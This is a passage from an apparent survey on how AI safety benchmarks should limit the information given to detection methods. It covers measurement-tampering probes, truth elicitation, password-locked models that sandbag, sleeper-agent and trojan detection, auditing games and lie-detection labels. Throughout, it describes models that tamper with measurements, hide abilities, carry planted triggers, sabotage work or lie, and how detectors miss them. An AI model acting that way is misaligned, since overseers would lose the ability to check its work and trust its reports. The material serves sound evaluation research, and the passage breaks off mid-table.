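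Even where the assumption holds, the probe can learn the wrong thing. The technique failed on a variant of the profit stories in which the researchers added a passage stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. With that passage, the model could predict inconsistency without inferring tampering, and the probe apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence. Such a probe would miss a perfect deception, which leaves the auditor nothing to find.

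### Eliciting the truth without measurements

Truth elicitation gives a method less information, because there are no measurements at all for the hard cases. Researchers have tried two main approaches. Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels and relies on patterns that true answers are supposed to have. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on labelled questions that people can check, in the hope that it will also answer correctly the questions they can't.

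An influential unsupervised method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, here written p(yes) and p(no). Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

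The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. The hope was that few properties other than truth would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions fits the formula equally well. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text a 1 and the "No" text a 0 when the question ends with the word "banana", and the reverse when it doesn't. The formula gives (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 in the first case and (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0 in the second. Both are perfect scores, although the probe's outputs don't depend on any fact about cats.

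This proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also checked whether training finds them. They had the methods classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. Two of them reliably separated the prompts by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly in many of its runs. In a more natural version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers note that the probes may simply have detected whether the word for Alice's view matched the word at the end of the prompt.

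These experiments show why a rule should cover distracting features as well as labels. A developer who knows about the bananas can delete them, which makes the method look as if it finds the truth, but a user with real data doesn't know which features to delete. The same applies to prompt wording. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling the model to interpret each question literally improved accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without labels, a user has no principled way to find the best wording.

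### A label-free method that matched true labels

The results looked much better in 2025. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the algorithm that Shrivastava and colleagues later struggled to reproduce. ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high value of

α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

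where α is a weight. To measure the first quantity, it shows the model all the labels except one and checks how probable the model finds the missing one. Contradictions include two different answers to the same mathematics problem that both have the label "true". The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds or revises labels one at a time. It usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

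The researchers then trained models on these labels. The models were 77.0% accurate at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% after training on the true labels. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, they were 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0%. The researchers thought the results were "too good to be true" and suspected that true labels had leaked into the training. They repeated the experiment on other datasets, copied the data to a file without the labels, and had a co-author replicate the findings with separate code.

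A leak may have survived these checks. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that ICM used a consistency check for TruthfulQA that groups answers by their true labels, so deleting the column of labels wouldn't help if the groups remained in the file. The leak probably doesn't explain most of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately lower without the consistency check. But "no labels" is too vague for a rule, and it would be better to forbid anything computed from the labels.

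The comparison with true labels was also less demanding than it seemed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was alone enough to recover 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and a ceiling given many true labels. The examples apparently showed the model what kind of task it had to do. A simple method that reused the model's own answers as examples and removed contradictions recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. When the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on true labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised methods they tested at that size, which did not include ICM, gained less or nothing. A method can therefore match a ceiling because the ceiling had few labels to learn from, so a rule should specify how many labels the ceiling gets.

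A method without labels also cannot find a concept that the model has no reason to think of. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the data or the task description pointed to the sun. A person has to supply some information about the goal. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes a family of methods, including ICM, in which the search for coherent labels is unsupervised but the training process as a whole is semi-supervised. A rule that bans labels should therefore specify which stages the ban covers.

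### Three facts that a method may not use

All these tests used convenient data, so Canavan and colleagues built less convenient datasets. They allowed a method to use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a language model that had completed only the first stage of training. They built three difficulties into the data: distracting features, unbalanced labels and questions without a true answer. For each difficulty, they withheld a corresponding fact during training but allowed the ceilings to use it.

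**Distracting features.** The researchers gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction unrelated to which was right. When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When one solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when one was in a different tense, most stayed within 2.

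Clearly asking for the right property did not ensure that a method would label by it. One prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but almost every method's labels agreed more closely with whether the statements were left-wing. Only methods that combined many probes avoided this. These methods did not solve a similar problem with online comments, where most methods detected toxicity at least as well as the sexual content that the prompt asked about.

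**Unbalanced labels.** CCS and similar methods may struggle when nearly all the training examples have the same label, because of a step they apply before training. They subtract the average activation of the "yes" texts from the activation of each "yes" text, and likewise for the "no" texts, so that the probe doesn't just learn to recognise the word "yes". Suppose that true texts have an activation of 1 in some direction and false texts have −1. If half the claims are correct, the "yes" texts average 0, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If all the claims are correct, every "yes" text is true and the average is 1, so the subtraction turns every activation into 0 and removes the information about truth as well as the information about the word.

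The results only partly match this explanation. As expected, CCS did much worse on mathematics problems when all the training solutions were correct, but it did as well as usual or better when they were all wrong. So results for unbalanced data are hard to predict, and a developer who knew the balance could choose whichever method happened to work on such data.

The test on computer commands was more realistic, and the methods that learned from its imbalanced training sets did poorly, partly because of the imbalance. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that scores were already low on balanced data because of distractions such as answer length.

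The command data also contains an accidental clue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A detector could use this difference without recognising an attack. The researchers disclosed it, so readers can be suspicious of a future method that does remarkably well on this dataset.

**Questions without a true answer.** The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated

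relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all the scores)

where the denominator gives the two kinds of item equal weight. If a method treats both kinds in the same way, the result is 50%. If it is confident about mathematics and gives every opinion the same middling score, the result approaches 100%. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. One that repeatedly learned from its own answers ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct.

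Users could easily tell opinions about gun laws from school mathematics, so for this dataset the ban withholds information they would have. The researchers concede that the mixture is unrealistic, but it stands in for harder cases, such as research questions that may be beyond the model, where users can't tell in advance which ones it can answer. The researchers trained one of the ceilings to give political claims a score of exactly 0.5, so the ceilings show how much the missing information would help.

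### When labelled easy examples help

Both rules allow labelled easy examples, which many users could realistically obtain. An overseer can check a four-line program by reading it, and a mathematician can check elementary proofs before asking for advanced ones. The trusted set in measurement tampering also consists of labelled easy examples, taken from a period when people still understood what the AI was doing.

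On the computer commands, easy examples helped more than anything else, although the easy task had nothing to do with computers. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, well above the methods trained on the imbalanced training sets. It didn't use those sets, so their imbalance could not affect it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same procedure reached only 0.67. A user with no labelled commands could not directly find out which of these results to expect.

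Easy examples are not enough when two explanations fit them equally well and only the hard cases distinguish them. In the trusted diamond programs, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" are true of exactly the same examples. A method that learns the second explanation makes mistakes only on fake positives, but it gets every one of those wrong. Adding more trusted examples of the same kind doesn't help, because both explanations fit those too.

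The trusted profit stories are in very simple English. In the untrusted ones, the AI often makes money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't, and outsiders sometimes try to make a successful AI look like a failure. Roger and colleagues found that probes trained on the trusted stories had AUROCs significantly below 0.5, which is worse than chance, so they tended to score fake positives above real ones. Reversing the scores would have made these probes useful, but a user wouldn't know to do that without labels from the untrusted set.

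By contrast, Mallen and colleagues recovered 75% of the gap with a probe trained on easier questions of the same kind as the hard ones. This suggests that a rule allowing easy labels should also describe how the easy cases differ from the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues require the easy task to be "significantly easier" but don't say how similar it may be to the hard one. A developer who knows the hard task could try many easy tasks and keep the one that happens to transfer best.

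The choice of easy examples can also depend on hidden facts. For the dataset of computer programs, Roger and colleagues defined the trusted set as functions of four lines or fewer, then used the true labels to remove short functions that were incorrect but still passed some of their tests. This step is defensible because a user could do the same by reading every short function, but the rule should state that this work is required. If users skipped it, their trusted set would contain false labels that the benchmark's trusted set does not.

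### The two rules side by side

| Information | Measurement tampering | Truth elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled easy cases | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hard cases without labels | Allowed | Allowed |
| Measurements of the hard cases | Allowed, although some are false | There are none |
| Labelled failures | No tampering, even partial | False statements from the easy task only |
| How common failures are | Users would not know, so a method should work at any rate | Forbidden during training |
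| Distracting features | No clause | Forbidden during training |
| Which items have a true answer | Every item has one | Forbidden during training |
| How the failure works | General properties of tampering, but nothing specific to the dataset | No clause |
| Extra information for the ceiling | True labels | True labels, and which items have no true answer |

The truth-elicitation rule is more explicit about the data, but it covers only the training phase, so it leaves open what developers may know when they design a method or choose its settings, such as which layer of the model to probe. It also has no clause on prompts. The prompt for the computer commands warns the model that a system administrator might be trying to download a malicious script from the internet, which is exactly what happens in the malicious sequences. A security team might well suspect this, so the hint is reasonable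 for some users, but developers wouldn't know to include it if the attack were of an unexpected kind. By the standard of the model rule, they should declare the hint and also report results with a more general warning.

The measurement-tampering rule limits how much developers may know about the failure, but this limit is hard to apply. Roger and colleagues wanted techniques that use only general properties of tampering, such as the tendency of failed attempts to leave traces. But they also looked for ways to build this property into their datasets. The score of 0.93 on the diamond programs is therefore good evidence that the technique works when failed tampering leaves traces, but not that real tampering will leave them.

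The permitted information may not remain available in deployment. The datasets are fixed, and nobody trained an AI to avoid detection on them. In the deployment that the researchers describe, the AI keeps learning from its rewards and earns nothing for inconsistent measurements, so it has an incentive to tamper with all the measurements or none. The researchers expected that this could leave very few inconsistent examples for the probe to learn from, and suggested making more by hand or training a copy of the AI to tamper in a safe environment. Rules for deployment would have to cover whether users may do either, because users could no longer count on the AI's own failed attempts to tamper for examples.

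## Rules about triggers, passwords and clean copies in models with planted behaviour

In benchmarks for measurement tampering and truth elicitation, most of the builder's secrets are about the data. When a builder trains a flaw into a model, the secrets are about the model itself: what triggers the flaw, what it looks like and how it got there. A company checking its own model could find out several of these things, but a customer with somebody else's model could find out very few.

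### Six things the builder has

| What the builder has | Would a real investigator have it? | What a method gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | No, unless an attack has already come to light | It can search prompts for the trigger or switch the flaw on at will |
| Matched prompts with and without the trigger | No, for the same reason | It can train a probe on the difference |
| The behaviour | Perhaps in general terms, such as "it may write insecure code" | It knows what to look for and can ignore everything else |
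| The data that planted the flaw | A developer may have it, but a customer doesn't | It may find the flaw by reading |
| A clean copy, meaning the model as it was before the planting | Often, if the suspect model is a modified version of a public one | It can subtract everything the two models share |
| The certainty that somebody planted something | No | It never has to conclude that a model is sound |

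How much a clean copy helps depends on the flaw. To find the trigger of the lantern model, an investigator could add each of 50,000 common words to a question and see which one changes the answer. She has to assume that the trigger is a single word, but she doesn't need a clean copy, because she can compare the model's answers with and without each word. If a model flatters everybody, she can't make that kind of comparison, so a copy from before the flattery training is much more useful.

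### Unlocking a model without the password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) shows how much a method can do without the trigger. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested whether evaluators could bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. This matters for tests of dangerous skills, because a model that underperforms on one could look safer than it is.

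Researchers trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one when it didn't. On programming problems, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion without the password. The task was to recover the hidden ability without the password. The locked model's score with the password served as the ceiling.

The elicitor, meaning whoever tries to bring out the ability, could train the locked model further using either demonstrations, which are problems with good answers, or a way to check whether the model's own answers were correct. The researchers generally avoided using demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, because a real elicitor wouldn't know which kind of answer the locked model could most easily produce. The two sources of answers were not always fully separate. The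 strong programming model had been trained on answers from GPT-4, and the elicitor also used GPT-4's answers for training.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, the model improved quickly but never reached the ceiling.

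Using so few demonstrations also makes the results easier to interpret. A model trained on thousands of programming solutions might learn to program from them, so the elicitor may have taught the skill rather than uncovered it. One solution is too few to teach a model to program. A rule that allows demonstrations should therefore state how many are allowed.

The rule should also state where the demonstrations come from. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the unlocked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below the ceiling. The subject of the demonstrations mattered less. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked performance on the others, even when each subject had its own password, but demonstrations from subjects outside the locking data were not very effective.

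An elicitor with no demonstrations could still train the model by rewarding correct answers. This training recovered most of the hidden performance on the programming and code-explanation tasks, provided the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were almost no correct solutions to reward.

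Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which real hidden abilities may differ:

- A password lock may be a simple rule inside the model, while real hiding may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
- A locked model still attempts the task, which gives rewards something to work on. A real model might never show a trace of the ability.
- The researchers trained the strong behaviour directly, so it may lie closer to the surface than a natural ability would.

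In a test on small models that learned a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards. Adding the lock late therefore probably made unlocking look easier than it should, but not by enough to overturn the main result, since the total number of demonstrations was still small.

The researchers still had privileged information, because they knew that the ability was there and could use the password to measure how good it was. An evaluator who trains a real model on 512 demonstrations and sees no improvement has no password to check whether the ability is absent or the demonstrations failed to bring it out.

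### Probes that never saw the trigger

Anthropic banned both the trigger and the bad behaviour from the training data for the sleeper-agent probe that scored an AUROC of 0.993. To keep to the ban, the researchers also graded the probe on newly generated coding questions, which were more varied than the ones used to plant the flaw. For the same reason, they did not reverse the scores of probes trained on questions with no clear answer, even where this would have helped.

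They used a clean copy only as a check. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same method did not separate prompts dated 2024 from prompts dated 2023, so it wasn't just detecting the date. It also didn't flag harmless questions dated 2024 in the sleeper agent, which suggests that it detected whether the model was about to misbehave.

The researchers had another reason to suspect that their way of planting the behaviour had made the signal easy to find. In the middle of the network, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was already whether they would set off the bad behaviour. The same worry applies to lie detectors tested on fine-tuned models.

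Later evidence shows that how a behaviour is planted can matter this much. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme to find hidden triggers run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It describes probes on 40 language models with planted triggers. The probes were allowed to use the trigger and labelled prompts. Their AUROC averaged 0.998 when the builders had trained the unwanted response to come straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Both figures use the best layer of each model, which nobody could choose without labels, but the comparison is fair.

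The same experiment shows how a probe can appear to detect a behaviour when it has only detected a word. In the first version, the prompts without the trigger had nothing in its place, and probes did well even on the model's raw input, before any processing. In the second version, the researchers put the last word of the trigger phrase into the harmless prompts as a decoy. Probes on the raw input fell to chance, but probes from about the fifth layer onwards still worked. For the lantern benchmark, a suitable decoy would be a cooking question that mentions a lantern and that the model answers honestly.

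### What a clean copy gives away

A detection technique can often legitimately use a clean copy of the model. Anybody can download a public model, train a trigger into it and upload the result under a similar name, but a suspicious user can also download the original and compare the two. According to Reese and colleagues, access to the original made detection significantly easier, because a detector could look for anything odd in the difference between the models. TrojAI therefore trained models from scratch when it had the resources, but it didn't have enough to do this for large language models.

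One of the programme's detectors shows how much the copy helped. The researchers ran this detector, which examined only a model's weights, with and without subtracting a reference model. Across six rounds of the contest, the subtraction raised the AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.07 in three rounds and made no difference in two. The largest gain was from 0.90 to 0.97, on models that answer questions about a text. In the remaining round, the detector was close to chance either way. These gains are modest, but the detector did not rely on the copy alone, since it had also learned from labelled examples of clean and poisoned models.

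A comparison of activations can reveal more, including the subject of the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues use such a comparison to check whether a model organism is realistic:

1. Run the organism and its clean copy on 10,000 ordinary web passages.
2. Average the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions in a passage.
3. Translate each average into 20 candidate words.
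4. Ask an AI judge how many of the words relate to the planted behaviour.

None of the passages needs to contain the trigger. The researchers convert the result to a scale on which 100% means that no word reveals the behaviour. Organisms that had learned a harmless quirk called CakeBake from documents scored about 75% to 78%. A set of medical organisms trained without added chat data scored at least 98.9%. An investigator with a clean copy would therefore get a strong hint about the first group and almost none about the second, although she has the same information under the rule in both cases.

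A rule that allows a clean copy should specify which copy. The user of a modified public model can get the exact original. But a company that fears a flaw arose during its own model's original training has no such copy, because no version has the same abilities without that training. It may have an earlier version, but that will differ from the final model in thousands of harmless ways. A method tested with the exact original may therefore work much less well for the company than its score suggests.

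### Contests that supply labelled models

TrojAI gave its entrants even more information. For each round, the US standards agency NIST published a set of practice models and labelled each one as clean or containing a trigger. It kept a test set and a further holdout set on its own machines. Entrants could submit detection programs about twice a day, and these ran on NIST's machines without a network connection. The organisers didn't send out the test models because people might have solved the problem by inspecting them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic tools.

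The TrojAI contest simulated the situation of an organisation that receives a model from somebody else and has no access to its training data. Such an organisation could make its own labelled practice models, but it wouldn't know how the attacker had planted the trigger. TrojAI's practice models were made by the same process as the test models, so entrants could learn how NIST planted triggers as well as what triggers look like in general.

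Some detectors scored much better on the practice models than on the test models, and detectors built for one round often did badly on another. One team's entries for the third round worked well there but poorly on the second and fourth, although all three rounds were about classifying images. In the round that the evaluators checked, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not leaked the answers.

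The organisers responded by giving entrants fewer practice models. The first round, in June 2020, came with 1,000, while a round on language models in October 2024 came with two, one clean and one poisoned. This is closer to a real investigator's position, and most teams managed to adapt their methods.

Entrants could also benefit from how well the triggers worked, which isn't usually thought of as a label. For a round on language models in April 2024, the organisers included a poisoned model only if its triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time, but an attacker with many chances may be content with a trigger that works half the time. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the included models. Reese and colleagues then tried the detectors on 12 models that had missed the cut-off because their triggers were less reliable. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about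 chance. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of test lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05, so a user can't assume either result.

TrojAI produced 19,264 models, roughly half of which contained triggers. The large number of clean models is a strength because it lets the organisers count false alarms. False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop weaknesses that look like planted ones. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass and then detect a cow wherever there is a meadow.

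The even split can still mislead a user about how far to trust an alarm. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 models are poisoned, it flags 450 poisoned models and 50 clean ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 are poisoned, its AUROC is the same, but it flags 9 poisoned models and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

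Clean models are just as useful for testing methods that remove triggers. TrojAI scored these methods by

fidelity = (fall in the trigger's success rate / original success rate) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before)

If a method reduces a trigger's success rate from 90% to 18% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score is the share of accuracy the model keeps. Developers who don't know which models are clean therefore have a reason to limit accuracy loss in all of them.

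### Searching for a behaviour nobody has described

In an auditing game, investigators receive a model with a hidden behaviour and have to work out what it is. Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model's answers earned rewards. In another game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Because the two games involved different hidden behaviours, comparing them can't show how much access mattered. A result like "three of four" is useful to somebody planning an audit only if the organiser also reports what each team could use: the chat interface, the weights, the training data or a clean copy.

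Games with people are also hard to repeat, since a team that has heard the answer can't play again. *AuditBench*, the set of 56 models from February 2026, instead uses an AI agent that starts afresh each time. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always has the chat interface and may also get one extra tool, such as a readout of the model's activations.

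The agent isn't given the behaviour, the trigger or the training data. But it is told in its instructions that somebody has inserted a "specific misaligned behavior", and it is reminded during the investigation that there is one to find. The instructions also list wrong answers, such as refusals, garbled text and giving in to standard jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). A real investigator could not rule these out so confidently.

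The three most successful tools got a further hint. Each uses a helper model to write many test prompts, and the helper's instructions say that the behaviour isn't harmful or toxic but relates to more general worries about AI safety. The main agent's instructions don't include this. The hint may not have made much difference, but it narrows the search, and tools without a helper didn't benefit from it. A fair comparison would give every tool the hint or remove it.

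Allowing the agent ten guesses is generous for another reason. *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours, each planted in four models, and Sheshadri and colleagues have published the list. An agent that had memorised it could submit any ten behaviours without examining the model and be right 10/14 = 71% of the time, whereas the best tool achieved 58.0%. The published results are unaffected if the agent hadn't seen the list, but later models may well have seen it in training. Future rules should ban use of the list, and the organiser should add unpublished behaviours.

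The detailed results show how far the planting method and the training against confessing changed the agent's success:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | What the agent achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 51.3% on average across tools, and 86.6% with the best tool |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | 82.6% with the best tool, but white-box tools did worse on average than chat alone |
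| Example conversations | Weaker | About 34% with chat alone, and much the same with white-box tools |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 22.2% on average, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points |

The best tool makes the model continue plain text instead of answering a user. This suits models that learned their behaviour from plain documents, so part of the tool's success comes from matching the planting method. An investigator who doesn't know how a flaw arose can't count on such a match, so for her the bottom row may be as good a guide as the top one.

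Because every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't show how often a tool would wrongly flag a clean model. This matters most for a tool that alters a model's activations to make it more honest, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. In *AuditBench*, these false reports misled the agent and reduced its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. In a real audit, they could lead to a clean model being judged faulty.

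The audits that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026 are closer to a real investigation in one respect, because the auditor has to report whether a bias exists at all. The researchers had trained medical models to let a patient's sex, age or race influence their answers, for instance by choosing low doses for Asian patients. But all 163 models were biased, so an auditor that always reported a bias would always have been right about whether one existed. The auditor also started with ten of the model's answers that showed the bias. A hospital that had already collected suspicious cases might have such examples, but someone doing a routine check before deployment would not.

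Even with this help, the auditor's success varied by bias, with racial bias the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. One likely reason is that some models mentioned their bias more often in their written reasoning. The more often a model did this, the better the auditor did without any white-box tools, with a correlation of 0.79. White-box tools helped with racial bias, but the honesty tool made the auditor slightly worse at finding age bias. An average over all three biases would hide these differences, so a rule should require separate results for each behaviour.

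### Why the sound models need training too

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign models in the test. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to sort the five models into saboteurs and benign models.

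He classified all of them correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. That margin is less secure than it sounds, because the benign models also raised red flags. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The automated agent's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs.

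The benign models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than the public version of Claude. Both had received extra training, one on internal company knowledge and the other on that knowledge plus documents about how Claude should behave. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version, the misalignment scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur. The auditor would then have been separating models with extra training from models without it.

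Extra training can leave marks unrelated to a flaw. When Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the training of their medical models, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. If every sound model in the test were the original model with no extra training, a detector could pick out the biased models by their bullet points. If the rule also allows a clean copy, the task is even easier, because the detector can clear any model identical to the copy.

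The test should still include untouched models, since a user may well have one and a method should not flag it as flawed. It should also include models that had similar training to the flawed ones but with harmless content. The organiser should report scores for these two groups separately and keep secret how many models are flawed. Five models can be labelled sound or flawed in 32 ways, but an auditor who knows that exactly three are flawed has only 10 to choose from.

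### A sample rule

The following rule is for a benchmark in which the test models are versions of one public chat model:

1. This benchmark stands for a company that has downloaded a modified version of a public chat model and wants to know whether it contains a harmful planted behaviour.
2. A method may use the weights and activations of the test model, the public original, and practice models that its developers make themselves. Developers must state how many practice models they used and how they planted the flaws.
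3. Neither the method nor its developers may use the triggers, prompts chosen because they contain a trigger or show the behaviour, the data that planted the behaviours, or any list of the behaviours in the test.
4. The test set contains models with planted behaviours, models with similar but harmless extra training, and unmodified copies of the original. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many there are of each.
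5. The organiser plants behaviours in at least two ways and includes some triggers that work only part of the time, as well as some behaviours that need no trigger. Prompts used for grading include decoys that resemble the triggers.
6. All instructions to AI investigators and their helper models must say that the test model may or may not contain a planted behaviour. They may not describe what kind of behaviour it could be.
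7. For each model, the method gives a probability that it contains a planted behaviour and up to three descriptions of what that behaviour might be. It may also answer "none".
8. The organiser reports the AUROC, the share of sound models that the method accuses at a cut-off fixed in advance, and the share of planted behaviours that it describes correctly. Results appear separately for each planting method, each behaviour and both kinds of sound model.
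9. If a method reports a harmful behaviour that the organiser did not plant, the organiser tests for it in the public original. Behaviours that turn out to be real are listed separately and do not count as false alarms.

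## Rules about deception labels in lie detection

In the lantern model, "Sydney" counts as a lie because the model answers "Canberra" whenever the trigger is missing. Labeling an answer a lie is a claim about what the model believes, which a transcript doesn't show. Builders of lie-detection benchmarks have to infer beliefs by questioning the model separately, so the label "lie" is harder to establish and less certain than "wrong answer". Rules on what information a lie detector may use therefore have to cover how the builders made the labels, as well as which labels the detector may learn from.

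### Measuring what a model believes

A model is usually said to lie if it states something it believes to be false. This definition comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. To measure what a model believes, dataset builders ask it the same question several times without any pressure to lie. If it keeps giving one answer and then contradicts that answer under pressure, they label the contradiction a lie. Sometimes there is evidence of the model's belief in the conversation itself. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for new datasets from the group behind Liars' Bench, gives the example of a model that sees its tests fail and then reports that the code runs.

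Sometimes this procedure produces no label. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Kretschmar and colleagues left two of their four models out of a test about self-description because those models didn't describe themselves consistently even under neutral conditions. There was therefore no measured belief to compare with a possible lie.

The definition also leaves out intent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, objects to one answer that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive. The model correctly says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg, so nobody who read the whole answer would be misled.

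Role-play causes more disagreement. If a prompt tells a model to be a flat-earther, the model will deny that the Earth is round. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) labels this a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anyone. Both positions are reasonable, but a detector can't satisfy both, so a rule should include the grader's definition of deception.

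Even with an agreed definition, many labels are doubtful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared neutral and pressured answers in 12 settings, then had GPT-5 review the suspected lies with all the background facts. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the discarded labels came from tests of whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, where the model had probably changed its answer at random. The review was also imperfect. In a check of at most ten examples per type of lie, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100%, depending on the type.

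Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found similar problems in a Liars' Bench dataset of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. An AI reviewer disagreed with 13% of the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's honest answers and 34% of the labels on its lies. Suppose the reviewer was right every time. A perfect detector would then flag only 66% of the supposed lies, and it would also flag 13% of the supposedly honest answers. For a detector that gives just two scores, "lie" and "honest", this means an AUROC of

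(1 + 0.66 − 0.13) / 2 = 0.765

A team that scored 0.95 on such data would have learned something about how the builders made the labels, not just about lying.

The procedure also favours lies that are easy to expose. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so builders can include only lies they can detect in at least one setting. The procedure would label a model honest if it gave the same false answer under neutral questioning.

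A detector may be able to repeat the procedure that the benchmark's builders used to label deception. If a model answers a chemistry question wrongly after the user mentions an attack, the detector can rerun the question without that mention and compare the answers. Anyone who can run the model can do this, so there is no reason to forbid it. But the detector is then recomputing the label, and it would fail on a model that lies in both cases. Its developers should declare that they use this step.

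### What Liars' Bench contains

The answers in Liars' Bench come from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Kretschmar and colleagues classify the lies by subject, which is either the world or the model itself, and by cause, which is either encouragement in the prompt or something the model learned in training. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe six of the seven datasets:

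| Dataset | Situation | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive, and the user asks whether a simple statement is correct | An answer that contradicts the model's belief |
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something about itself, such as that it is human | A claim that contradicts its usual self-description |
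| Harm-pressure choice | The user mentions a harmful plan and asks a multiple-choice question about biology or computer security | A different choice from the one it makes without the plan |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The user mentions a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | A denial of knowledge that the model has shown elsewhere |
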